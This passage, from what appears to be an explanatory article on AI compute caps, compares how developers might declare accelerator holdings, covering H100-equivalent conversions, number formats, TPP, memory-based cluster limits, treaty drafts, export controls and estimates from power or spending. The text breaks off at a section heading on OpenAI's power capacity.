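# Comparing Declared Compute and Accelerator Holdings Under a Compute Cap

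## What a compute cap limits and what developers would declare

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power that an AI developer or a state may hold or use. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps since at least 2023, mostly to slow or stop work on AI systems that people might be unable to control. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) called for a global cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, with a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI. Whoever enforces a cap has to compare different parties' reports of their computing power, which vary in their units, their dates and their rules about whose hardware counts.

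An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. Training sets a model's internal numbers (its weights) from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which engineers measure in two ways. FLOP is the total number of operations done, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do them. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

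The word "compute" covers both. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defines it as the hardware and also as the amount of calculation that a training run takes, so a "compute cap" remains ambiguous until its drafters choose. Time connects the two:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers (which doubles their peak speed) at 50 per cent utilisation do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

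A compute cap limits arithmetic rather than what AI systems can do because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can count chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that the computing power needed for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and that the large data centres involved are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), compares AI hardware to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to make. He thinks auditors could account for the hardware with little ambiguity "once good rules for doing so are developed", though developing those rules is much of the difficulty.

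A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which states assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the party demonstrating compliance the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state may be both. Some checks need no cooperation. For instance, a rival can use satellite images to see roughly how much data-centre construction is under way in a country, but it can learn very little from them about which calculations the chips inside perform. A cap on use therefore depends more on declarations and access than a cap on hardware does.

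### Capping what a developer holds

The simplest cap limits the total stock of accelerators. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes hardware caps, which restrict capacity, from FLOP caps, which restrict total operations and might work as a budget that resets at regular intervals. A developer under a hardware cap can still perform more operations by running its chips for longer.

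The AI Diffusion rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, is probably the closest any government has come to writing a holdings cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the rule sorted countries into tiers, giving the first tier almost unrestricted access to advanced GPUs and putting strict caps on the second to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule limited access by country and did not cap each developer's holdings. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

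Under a holdings cap, the developer declares how many accelerators of each type it holds on a given date, with some rule for chips that it rents, lends or has not yet unpacked. It need not disclose what the chips are used for, which appeals to companies and militaries with secrets to keep. But the cap is blunt, because a chip used to answer customers' questions counts as much toward it as a chip used to train the next model.

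### Capping clusters and training runs: the MIRI draft

Large-scale training needs thousands of accelerators, usually exchanging data at high speed, so a treaty could restrict either the connected cluster or the individual training run without limiting total holdings. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that restricts both. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have each party ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

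A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those published models and could only limit how much people improve them.

The main threshold is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold to leave a margin, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year.

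A limit on long calculations is hard to enforce if anyone may keep fast hardware in private. The draft therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 H100 chips) to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. A declared facility could hold 100,000 chips, because the limit of 16 applies only to unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so most hobbyists would fall well below the limit, and a cluster of that size would need the two years calculated above to reach the scale of a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the limit may still have to drop to eight.

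Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, decides policy by consensus, approves challenge inspections and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General heads the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the tracking of chips and the monitoring of their use, and proposes changes to the thresholds. Either Council member can veto the Body's decisions. The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Anyone comparing declarations would therefore have to check which limit applied on which day.

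Under the cluster rule, each party must file a register of the chips in its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnections, with serial numbers where they exist. Broken chips count as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. The limit on training runs requires a separate filing before each run above 10²² FLOP, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Neither document can replace the other, since even a perfect register doesn't show whether the chips were used that year for one forbidden run or ten thousand permitted ones.

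Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They would not rely on the numbers alone, and would also ban much research into better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives some independent support for that choice. It calculated what fraction of a catalogue of past algorithmic advances would have fitted under various caps, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The measure is preliminary and covers only past techniques, which researchers found when hardware was smaller.

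### How the proposed thresholds compare

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025), and the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the figures from all four, with speeds also converted into the equivalent number of H100s at their peak 16-bit speed.

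| Proposal | Operations forbidden above | Speed forbidden above | Licence, report or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training) | none | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

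The strictest and loosest limits on operations differ by a factor of a thousand, but this comparison is only rough because the figures in a column of the table do not all limit the same thing.

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s limits how fast any one AI system may run, measured by the rate of computation behind its outputs, rather than how much hardware a company may hold. A company with a million H100s, which together run about ten times that fast, would still comply if it split them among enough separate models. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, which is broader than a single training run. To match these caps, developers would declare the FLOP used to train and operate each large model and the speed at which it runs. Aguirre would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and move over time to figures that the chips sign cryptographically.

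The scope of the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path* is less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit on processing speed without specifying whether it applies to a cluster, a data centre or a company. A related brief for British policymakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, comes from ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works. It would require data centres and cloud providers to hold a licence above a lower threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which makes a per-facility limit the more likely reading of *A Narrow Path*. The arithmetic is consistent with that reading, since a facility at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach the forbidden 10²⁷ FLOP. But this is still an inference, and a verifier could not work from it. A company with five sites of 8,000 H100s each would comply with a per-facility limit but have four times the capacity that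 a per-company limit would allow.

Al Ramiah's row needs a smaller correction. Koopmanschap and Barten class the 10²⁵ FLOP figure as a prohibition, but the white paper gives it as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny, alongside a cluster figure of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### Capping the share that goes to research

A developer could also keep all its chips and accept limits on how it divides them among uses. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a version of this in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). American companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside users (external inference) and at least 25 per cent on safety work whose code and outputs they publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including secret work on more capable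 models. Because of the publication rule, auditors would not have to judge whether a given experiment is really about safety. Lifland and colleagues wrote the proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

Under a share cap, a developer would declare how it used its compute over a period, in what is sometimes called a compute allocation disclosure. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that both the total and its parts are accurate. A developer gains by hiding chips under a holdings cap, but under a share cap it can also gain by reporting inference that never happened, which inflates the total and makes the same research a smaller fraction of it.

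A company that doubles its chips also doubles the absolute amount of research it can do with a 5 per cent share, and the percentages don't prevent it from adding chips. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimums in response, which might be enough if the measurements were good and the adjustments quick.

### What is in force in December 2026

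No known law or accord caps the computing power that a developer may hold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold in FLOP, but crossing it gives the model's provider extra duties rather than making the training illegal. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, used FLOP thresholds to require reports. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips but do not cap anyone's total.

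None of the reported commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 limits chips, clusters or training runs, or requires a company to declare what it holds. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that President Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and create board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. These steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later legislation. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

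The industry's own calls for a slowdown were more ambitious, if not more detailed. In the essay reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei suggested an international "speed limit" on AI models that improve themselves, and compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. He ranked it among the harder agreements to reach. Another difficulty is that a speed limit on AI progress first needs a unit of measurement, whereas inspectors can simply count missiles. Compute is the obvious candidate, but counting it also requires agreed rules, as a small example shows.

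### Three declarations that do not match

Suppose that a treaty limits every developer to one million H100-equivalents on 31 December 2026, and that three invented companies send in declarations.

Alder reports 700,000 accelerators as of 30 June. The total covers the chips it owns, which span several generations, but not those it rents. Another 200,000 will arrive before the end of the year.

Birch reports 1.5 gigawatts as of 31 December. This is the full electrical capacity of its data centres, including power for cooling and for a large hall that Birch leases to Cedar.

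Cedar reports that it spent $20 billion on computing in the financial year that ended on 31 March. The money paid for chips, networking equipment, and rent to Birch for the hall where Cedar keeps its own accelerators.

Alder's 700,000 chips may already amount to well over a million H100-equivalents, even though the figure looks safely below the limit, because a newer accelerator can do the work of several H100s. That total excludes the autumn deliveries and the rented machines. Birch's gigawatts and Cedar's dollars cannot be compared with the limit until someone estimates how many chips they represent, and Cedar's figure is nine months old. An official who made those estimates and compared the results would count the chips in the shared hall twice, once through Birch's electricity and once through Cedar's spending, and would leave out the chips that Alder rents.

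## Converting different chips into one unit

Nobody can compare Alder's 700,000 accelerators with a limit of one million H100-equivalents before deciding how many H100s each of them is worth. The usual method goes by peak speed. For every type of chip, multiply the number of chips by that chip's peak rate, add up the results, and divide by the peak rate of a single H100:

H100-equivalents = (n₁ × r₁ + n₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ r(H100)

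Suppose half of Alder's chips are H100s and half are GB200s, a newer Nvidia product that runs 2.53 times as fast. The fleet then totals 350,000 + 885,500, or about 1.24 million H100-equivalents (H100e), which puts Alder over the limit before its autumn deliveries arrive.

Converting chips into one unit takes only simple arithmetic, but every chip has several peak rates, and the choice between them can change the result by a factor of two or more.

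### Number formats and sparse figures

A number format sets how many binary digits (bits) a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so shorter formats are less precise, but a chip can multiply numbers in them faster. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

A cap that states a speed without a number format is therefore ambiguous. The limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* equals about 10,100 H100s at 16 bits but about 5,050 at 8 bits. A developer with 8,000 H100s would be well under the limit at 16 bits and far over it at 8 bits.

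Even "8-bit" can be too vague, because the numbers may be either floating-point (with a movable point, as in scientific notation) or integers. The H100 handles both at the same speed, but the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), a 2025 Nvidia chip, is much slower on integers. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of the manufacturer's specifications, gives a rack of 72 B300s a speed of 720 petaFLOPS on 8-bit floating-point numbers and 23 on 8-bit integers (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second). By its integer rate, a B300 counts as less than a tenth of an H100. A treaty that specified only "8-bit" could permit this measure, even though it is unfair.

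Manufacturers also often quote "sparse" figures. If half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, recent Nvidia chips can skip the multiplications by zero. The sparse rate includes these skipped operations, which the dense rate leaves out. In a technical post on the B300, Nvidia lists the H100's generation at 2 petaFLOPS dense and 4 sparse for 8-bit numbers. An official can't convert every sparse figure to a dense one by halving it, because the same table lists the B300 at 15 petaFLOPS dense and 20 sparse for 4-bit numbers.

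Published articles contain mistakes of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaFLOPS for the older B200 and 10 for the B300, apparently comparing a dense figure with a sparse one. Nvidia's own table lists 5 petaFLOPS dense for both generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, published when the chip was first announced, gave 7.5 with a question mark, on the assumption that 8-bit speed would rise in proportion to 4-bit speed. An official who relied on these articles could have valued the B300 at 3.8 or 5.1 H100s, when the correct 8-bit value is about 2.5.

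### Three conventions

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists, uses the dense 8-bit rate. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains this choice by the wide use of 8-bit formats for inference and, at the major developers, for training. Some older chips have no 8-bit arithmetic, so its *AI Chip Owners* uses their 16-bit rate in the formula instead. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit arithmetic would count as half an H100. This seems fair, because the chip would have to do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed.

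This convention lets us compare fleets of different chips. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or 0.656 of an H100, so a million of them make about 656,000 H100e. A fleet of 260,000 GB200s, at 2.53 H100e each, makes about 658,000. The two fleets are about equal in H100e, although the Trainium2 fleet has nearly four times as many chips and draws more power.

The MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) uses the 16-bit rate, defining an H100-equivalent (H100e) as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or a total processing performance of 15,824, the American export control measure described below. It has a separate rule for training runs, which counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its declared total by training at 8 bits. The two rules do not quite fit together, because a cluster rated at 16 H100e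 by its 16-bit speed can accumulate countable operations twice as fast when it runs at 8 bits.

Total processing performance (TPP) avoids picking a format by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

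MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which datasheets count as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The two differ only because of rounding.

The rule's technical notes answer most questions about how to calculate TPP. The calculation uses the highest dense rate that the manufacturer advertises, whatever the chip achieves in practice. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. If it contains several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

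(The number 15,824 appears in the MIRI draft twice, as the TPP of one H100 and as the combined TFLOP/s of sixteen. This is a coincidence of 16 bits and 16 chips, and a hasty reader could go wrong by a factor of 16.)

BIS now applies TPP to whole data centres as well as single chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits chip exports to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if the data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, counting linked data centres together (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, as in the licence application instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces. At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 758 H100s, close to the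 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Declarations may also arrive in commercial or national units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) identifies at least five different public meanings of "standard compute unit". One, used for a futures contract that the American derivatives exchange CME Group announced in May 2026, is an H100 running at 16 bits for an hour. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in units of 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for an hour, so an H100 at full speed delivers about 3.2 units every hour. Like kilowatt-hours, these units measure use, and converting them into a number of chips requires knowing how many hours the chips ran. Chinese statistical conventions for national totals measure capacity, but they start from theoretical peaks at 32 bits. A treaty between the United States and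 China would need a way to convert those totals too, and the only reliable way is to start from the list of chips behind each one.

### The B300 test

Epoch AI points out that the choice of convention hardly matters for most chips, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The conventions give different results when a manufacturer speeds up one format but not the others, as Nvidia did with the B300. The table compares the B300 with the H100 and the GB200, using dense rates in petaFLOPS.

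| Chip | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | H100e at 8 bits | TPP | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | none | 1.00 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 5 | 10 | 2.53 | 40,000 | 2.53 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 5 | 15 | 2.53 | 60,000 | 3.79 |
| B300 in a DGX server | 4.5 | 13.5 | 2.27 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

The last row uses Nvidia's published specifications for its eight-chip DGX B300 server, which runs the chips a little slower. A B300 in one of these servers is 10 per cent slower than a GB200 at 8-bit precision but has a 35 per cent higher TPP, entirely because of its 4-bit speed.

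A developer with 260,000 B300s in GB300 racks would declare about 658,000 H100e at 8 bits, comfortably under a million-chip cap, but about 986,000 by TPP, barely under it. The new export rule shows the same effect at a smaller scale, since either 300 GB200s or 200 B300s reach its threshold of 12 million. The MIRI draft gives two definitions of an H100-equivalent, joined by "or", without specifying which an inspector should use. They agree for the H100 itself, but value a B300 at 2.53 by 16-bit speed and 3.79 by TPP.

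The better answer depends on how useful 4-bit arithmetic is for training. Nvidia presents its 4-bit format mainly as a way to run finished models, with accuracy often within about 1 per cent of the 8-bit result. If a cap is meant to restrain training, and developers still train mostly at 8 bits or more, TPP overstates the B300's capacity. If they learn to train well at 4 bits, the 8-bit ratio will understate it. For now, a fixed format (dense, 8-bit, floating-point) looks like the better basis for a cap on training capacity, though TPP looks safer if drafters worry more about missing capacity than about overcounting it.

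Manufacturers' headline comparisons can mix speeds at different precisions, which makes them unsuitable for converting chips into one unit. Nvidia advertises the B300 as 7.5 times as fast as an H100, but it gets that figure by dividing the B300's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed.

### What counts as one chip

The word "chip" is also ambiguous for the B300, because its package holds two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each about as large as the factory's equipment can print. A very fast link joins the dies, and software treats them as a single accelerator. Nvidia calls the pair one GPU, and the rates in the table are for the pair.

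For a cap on total capacity, the declarant can count either dies or packages, provided that the count and the conversion rate use the same unit. Two dies at 1.26 H100e each have about the same capacity as one package at 2.53. A more likely source of confusion is the "superchip", the board on which Nvidia mounts two GPUs and a CPU. GB200 is properly the name of that board, but the figure of 2.53 H100e is for one of its GPUs. If the developer with 260,000 GB200s was counting boards, it has 520,000 GPUs, or about 1.3 million H100e. That puts it well over the cap instead of at two-thirds of it, even though its declared count was accurate.

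*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) records whether each published figure describes a chip, a card or a complete system. It lists a Google TPU as a chip, an H100 as a card and a Cerebras CS-3 as a system. A declaration form could include a column for the same information.

BIS applies export controls to each chip separately, so a manufacturer could get under a per-chip limit by making its chips smaller. The 2023 rule therefore added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into the equivalent of a few restricted ones. A chip with a TPP of 1,600, a tenth of an H100's, falls under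 the strictest controls if its performance density reaches 5.92.

Measuring area also requires rules about what to count. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) summarises the BIS guidance for packages made of several small dies, or chiplets, which counts every logic chiplet with non-planar transistors and every layer of logic stacked on logic, but excludes memory stacks. A cap on total capacity doesn't need to measure area, because a thousand small chips add as much to the total as a hundred chips that are ten times as fast.

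### Memory and the covered cluster

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts memory as well as speed. It requires monitoring for any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips that exceeds either 16 H100e or 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, which is the total for sixteen H100s at 80 GB each. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if their host machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be a covered cluster even if they were not connected.

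The memory test changes the result for the H200, which does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Ten H200s have 1,410 GB and form a covered cluster, though their combined speed is only 10 H100e. Nine H200s have 1,269 GB and do not form one. Sixteen H100s are also allowed, because they reach both limits without exceeding either.

At this scale, the memory limit also resolves the disagreement over the B300, because an owner could keep only four unmonitored under either definition. Each B300 has 288 GB of memory, so five would exceed the limit. Without the memory limit, an owner could keep six by 16-bit speed but only four by TPP.

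Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent covert distributed training, in which several clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, train one model together over slower connections. They still regard speed as the more important measure. Anyone setting a cap on a developer's total holdings would need to decide whether to limit memory too, because an H200 and an H100 count the same in H100e even though the H200 has more memory.

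### Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip reaches its peak only if its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its own memory, is high enough to keep it supplied with data. In training, a chip typically reuses each number it fetches many times, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. When a model is writing a reply, the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for every word or so and does little arithmetic with each one, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Reuther and colleagues note that generative models have made high bandwidth more important for this reason.

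Converting chips by peak speed ignores differences in memory bandwidth. The H200 has 43 per cent more bandwidth than the H100 and should run many models faster, but both count as one H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges that an H100e from an AMD MI300X may be more or less effective than one from a Google TPU or a B300, depending on the job, and considers the conversion most accurate for training. That would be good enough for a cap aimed at the largest training runs. It is less suitable for a cap on all the chips a developer holds, because developers also use a lot of inference in research, for instance when a model learns by trial and error from its own answers.

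American regulators have already had to deal with a chip that exploits the gap. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under the export limits, cutting its arithmetic speed but keeping its fast memory. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urged the government to stop the shipments and write stronger controls on inference chips. When BIS eased the rules for some sales to China in January 2026, it set limits on memory bandwidth as well as speed. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, while a B300 meets neither.

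Separate limits on arithmetic performance and bandwidth work well for deciding whether a chip may be exported. They are much less useful for a compute cap, which needs a single total, because there is no agreed way to convert between the two.

The more radical alternative is to measure what chips deliver. Li and colleagues tested a metering system that does this on ten eight-chip servers in Shanghai with a mixture of American and Chinese chips. Their calibrated ratings for AMD's MI300X differed by 74 per cent from ratings projected from its datasheet. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, the gap was 31 per cent in the opposite direction. If those numbers are right, using peak specifications to compare an American fleet with a Chinese one, as a treaty would have to do, would give badly wrong results. But Li and colleagues work for the company developing the system, which has an interest in promoting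 it, and they state that outsiders cannot reproduce the calibrated values from the manufacturers' datasheets.

Measured performance also changes with software. Nvidia reports that software updates alone raised the output of its B300 systems on one well-known model by up to 2.7 times in six months. Under a measured unit, a developer at 40 per cent of its cap in October could be over the limit by April without buying any chips. Benchmarks usually reward high scores, but a cap would give every declarant a reason to score low, and running software badly is easy to do and hard to prove.

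Peak specifications don't have this problem, and anybody can check them. Reuther and colleagues compiled peak figures for more than a hundred accelerators from public sources such as research papers, the trade press and company benchmarks. A rival government could do the same without entering a data centre, and two honest officials would get the same total from the same list of chips. For a cap between parties who distrust each other, these advantages seem more important than accuracy about any particular workload.

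Datasheets are less reliable when the company that publishes them also holds the chips. Google designs its own TPUs and, by Epoch AI's estimate, held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Under a cap, verifiers would calculate Google's total from Google's own datasheets, which would give it an incentive to understate the next TPU's performance. Testing is useful here as a check on the datasheet. BIS (2026) already requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the performance of chips such as the H200 before their sale to China. A treaty body could run a sample of each new chip type at full speed on simple multiplications and reject any declared peak that the sample exceeded.

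### Ozone weights and older export measures

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, adds up different substances with the same formula that H100e uses for chips. It gives each substance a weight called its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, once a common refrigerant, takes the place of the H100 and has a weight of 1. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, and halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each substance by that substance's weight and adds up the results, so 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 make 1,300 weighted tonnes.

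The Montreal Protocol lists its weights in an annex, so countries only need to measure tonnes. The weights are not especially accurate. Later scientific estimates put halon-1301 nearer to 15 than 10, but the treaty kept 10, although it allows for revision. The number still worked as a counting rule because every country used the same one. The protocol also sets separate limits for CFCs and halons, so a country cannot offset an excess of one by producing less of the other. A compute treaty could likewise keep separate totals for speed and memory instead of converting one into the other.

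The analogy fails in one important respect because chip companies can redesign their chips to get a lower weight, while nobody can redesign CFC-11. For much of the history of American export controls, the measure used has lagged behind the hardware.

In the 1990s, the United States rated computers for export control by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second and adjusted for the length of the numbers. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limits, so the threshold for sales to countries such as China and Russia rose from 2,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. It counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. Intel still publishes APP values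 for its processors.

APP is based on a chip's speed on 64-bit numbers. That made sense when the worry was scientific supercomputers, which need that precision to simulate things like nuclear explosions, but it is useless for AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers. Tom's Hardware lists the B200 at 40 TFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers and the B300 at 1.39 TFLOP/s, so the newer B300 has about 1/29 the APP of the B200.

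In October 2022, BIS began using speed multiplied by bit length to control AI chips, a measure it later named TPP, together with a limit on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the connection limit a year later and introduced performance density. Nvidia then released the H20, after which BIS introduced the limit on bandwidth.

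A compute cap would create a similar incentive to design chips that score low in the unit it counts, but buyers would benefit from those chips as well as sellers. If the treaty counts 8-bit speed, the most attractive chip to own is one that is slow at 8 bits and fast at 4. Nvidia built the B300 that way for ordinary commercial reasons, but a designer trying to get around an 8-bit cap would start with much the same design.

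## Estimating chips from power and spending

The H100e formula requires a list of chips, but Birch declared only its 1.5 gigawatts and Cedar only its $20 billion. Epoch AI (2026) finds that real developers also rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so it often has to estimate their computing power from electricity or spending.

An official can estimate the number of chips by dividing the declared power by the watts each chip needs, or the declared spending by the price of each chip. Both estimates are difficult because watts and prices vary a lot between chips, and the declared total often includes power or spending for other things.

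### From gigawatts to chips

An accelerator sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and switches connect the servers to each other. IT power is the power that all this computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio between them:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

For Nvidia's GB200 at full load, Epoch AI estimates that the server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. Together, these factors mean the facility draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. A GPU of about 1,200 watts therefore needs about 2,090 watts of IT power and 2,900 watts of facility power.

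These factors differ between servers and between buildings. For H100 servers, Epoch AI has used an overhead of 1.82 instead of 1.53. PUE is usually an average over a year, but a declaration of capacity needs the peak ratio, which is slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. In its *Methodology* for data centres, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. One gigawatt of facility power could then provide 710 to 830 megawatts of IT power.

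The type of chip matters more. The table uses the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and dense 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.656 | 754 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,142 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 |

Birch's 1.5 gigawatts is facility power. If Birch runs only H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4, it has about 740,000 H100e. If it runs only GB200s at a peak PUE of 1.2, it has about 1.5 million. Birch could therefore declare its power accurately and be either well under a limit of one million H100e or 50 per cent over it.

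The fleets of a million Trainium2s and 260,000 GB200s each amount to about 657,000 H100e, but the Trainium2s draw about 870 megawatts of IT power and the GB200s about 540. Epoch AI's average for a mixture of Nvidia's H100-generation and newer chips is 945 H100e per megawatt. An official who knew only each fleet's power and applied that average would estimate 820,000 H100e for the Trainium2 fleet and 510,000 for the GB200 fleet.

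An electricity bill is a worse basis for estimating chip numbers than a statement of power capacity. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centres at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An estimate from metered energy that assumes the chips always run at full power would therefore undercount them by 20 to 40 per cent.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

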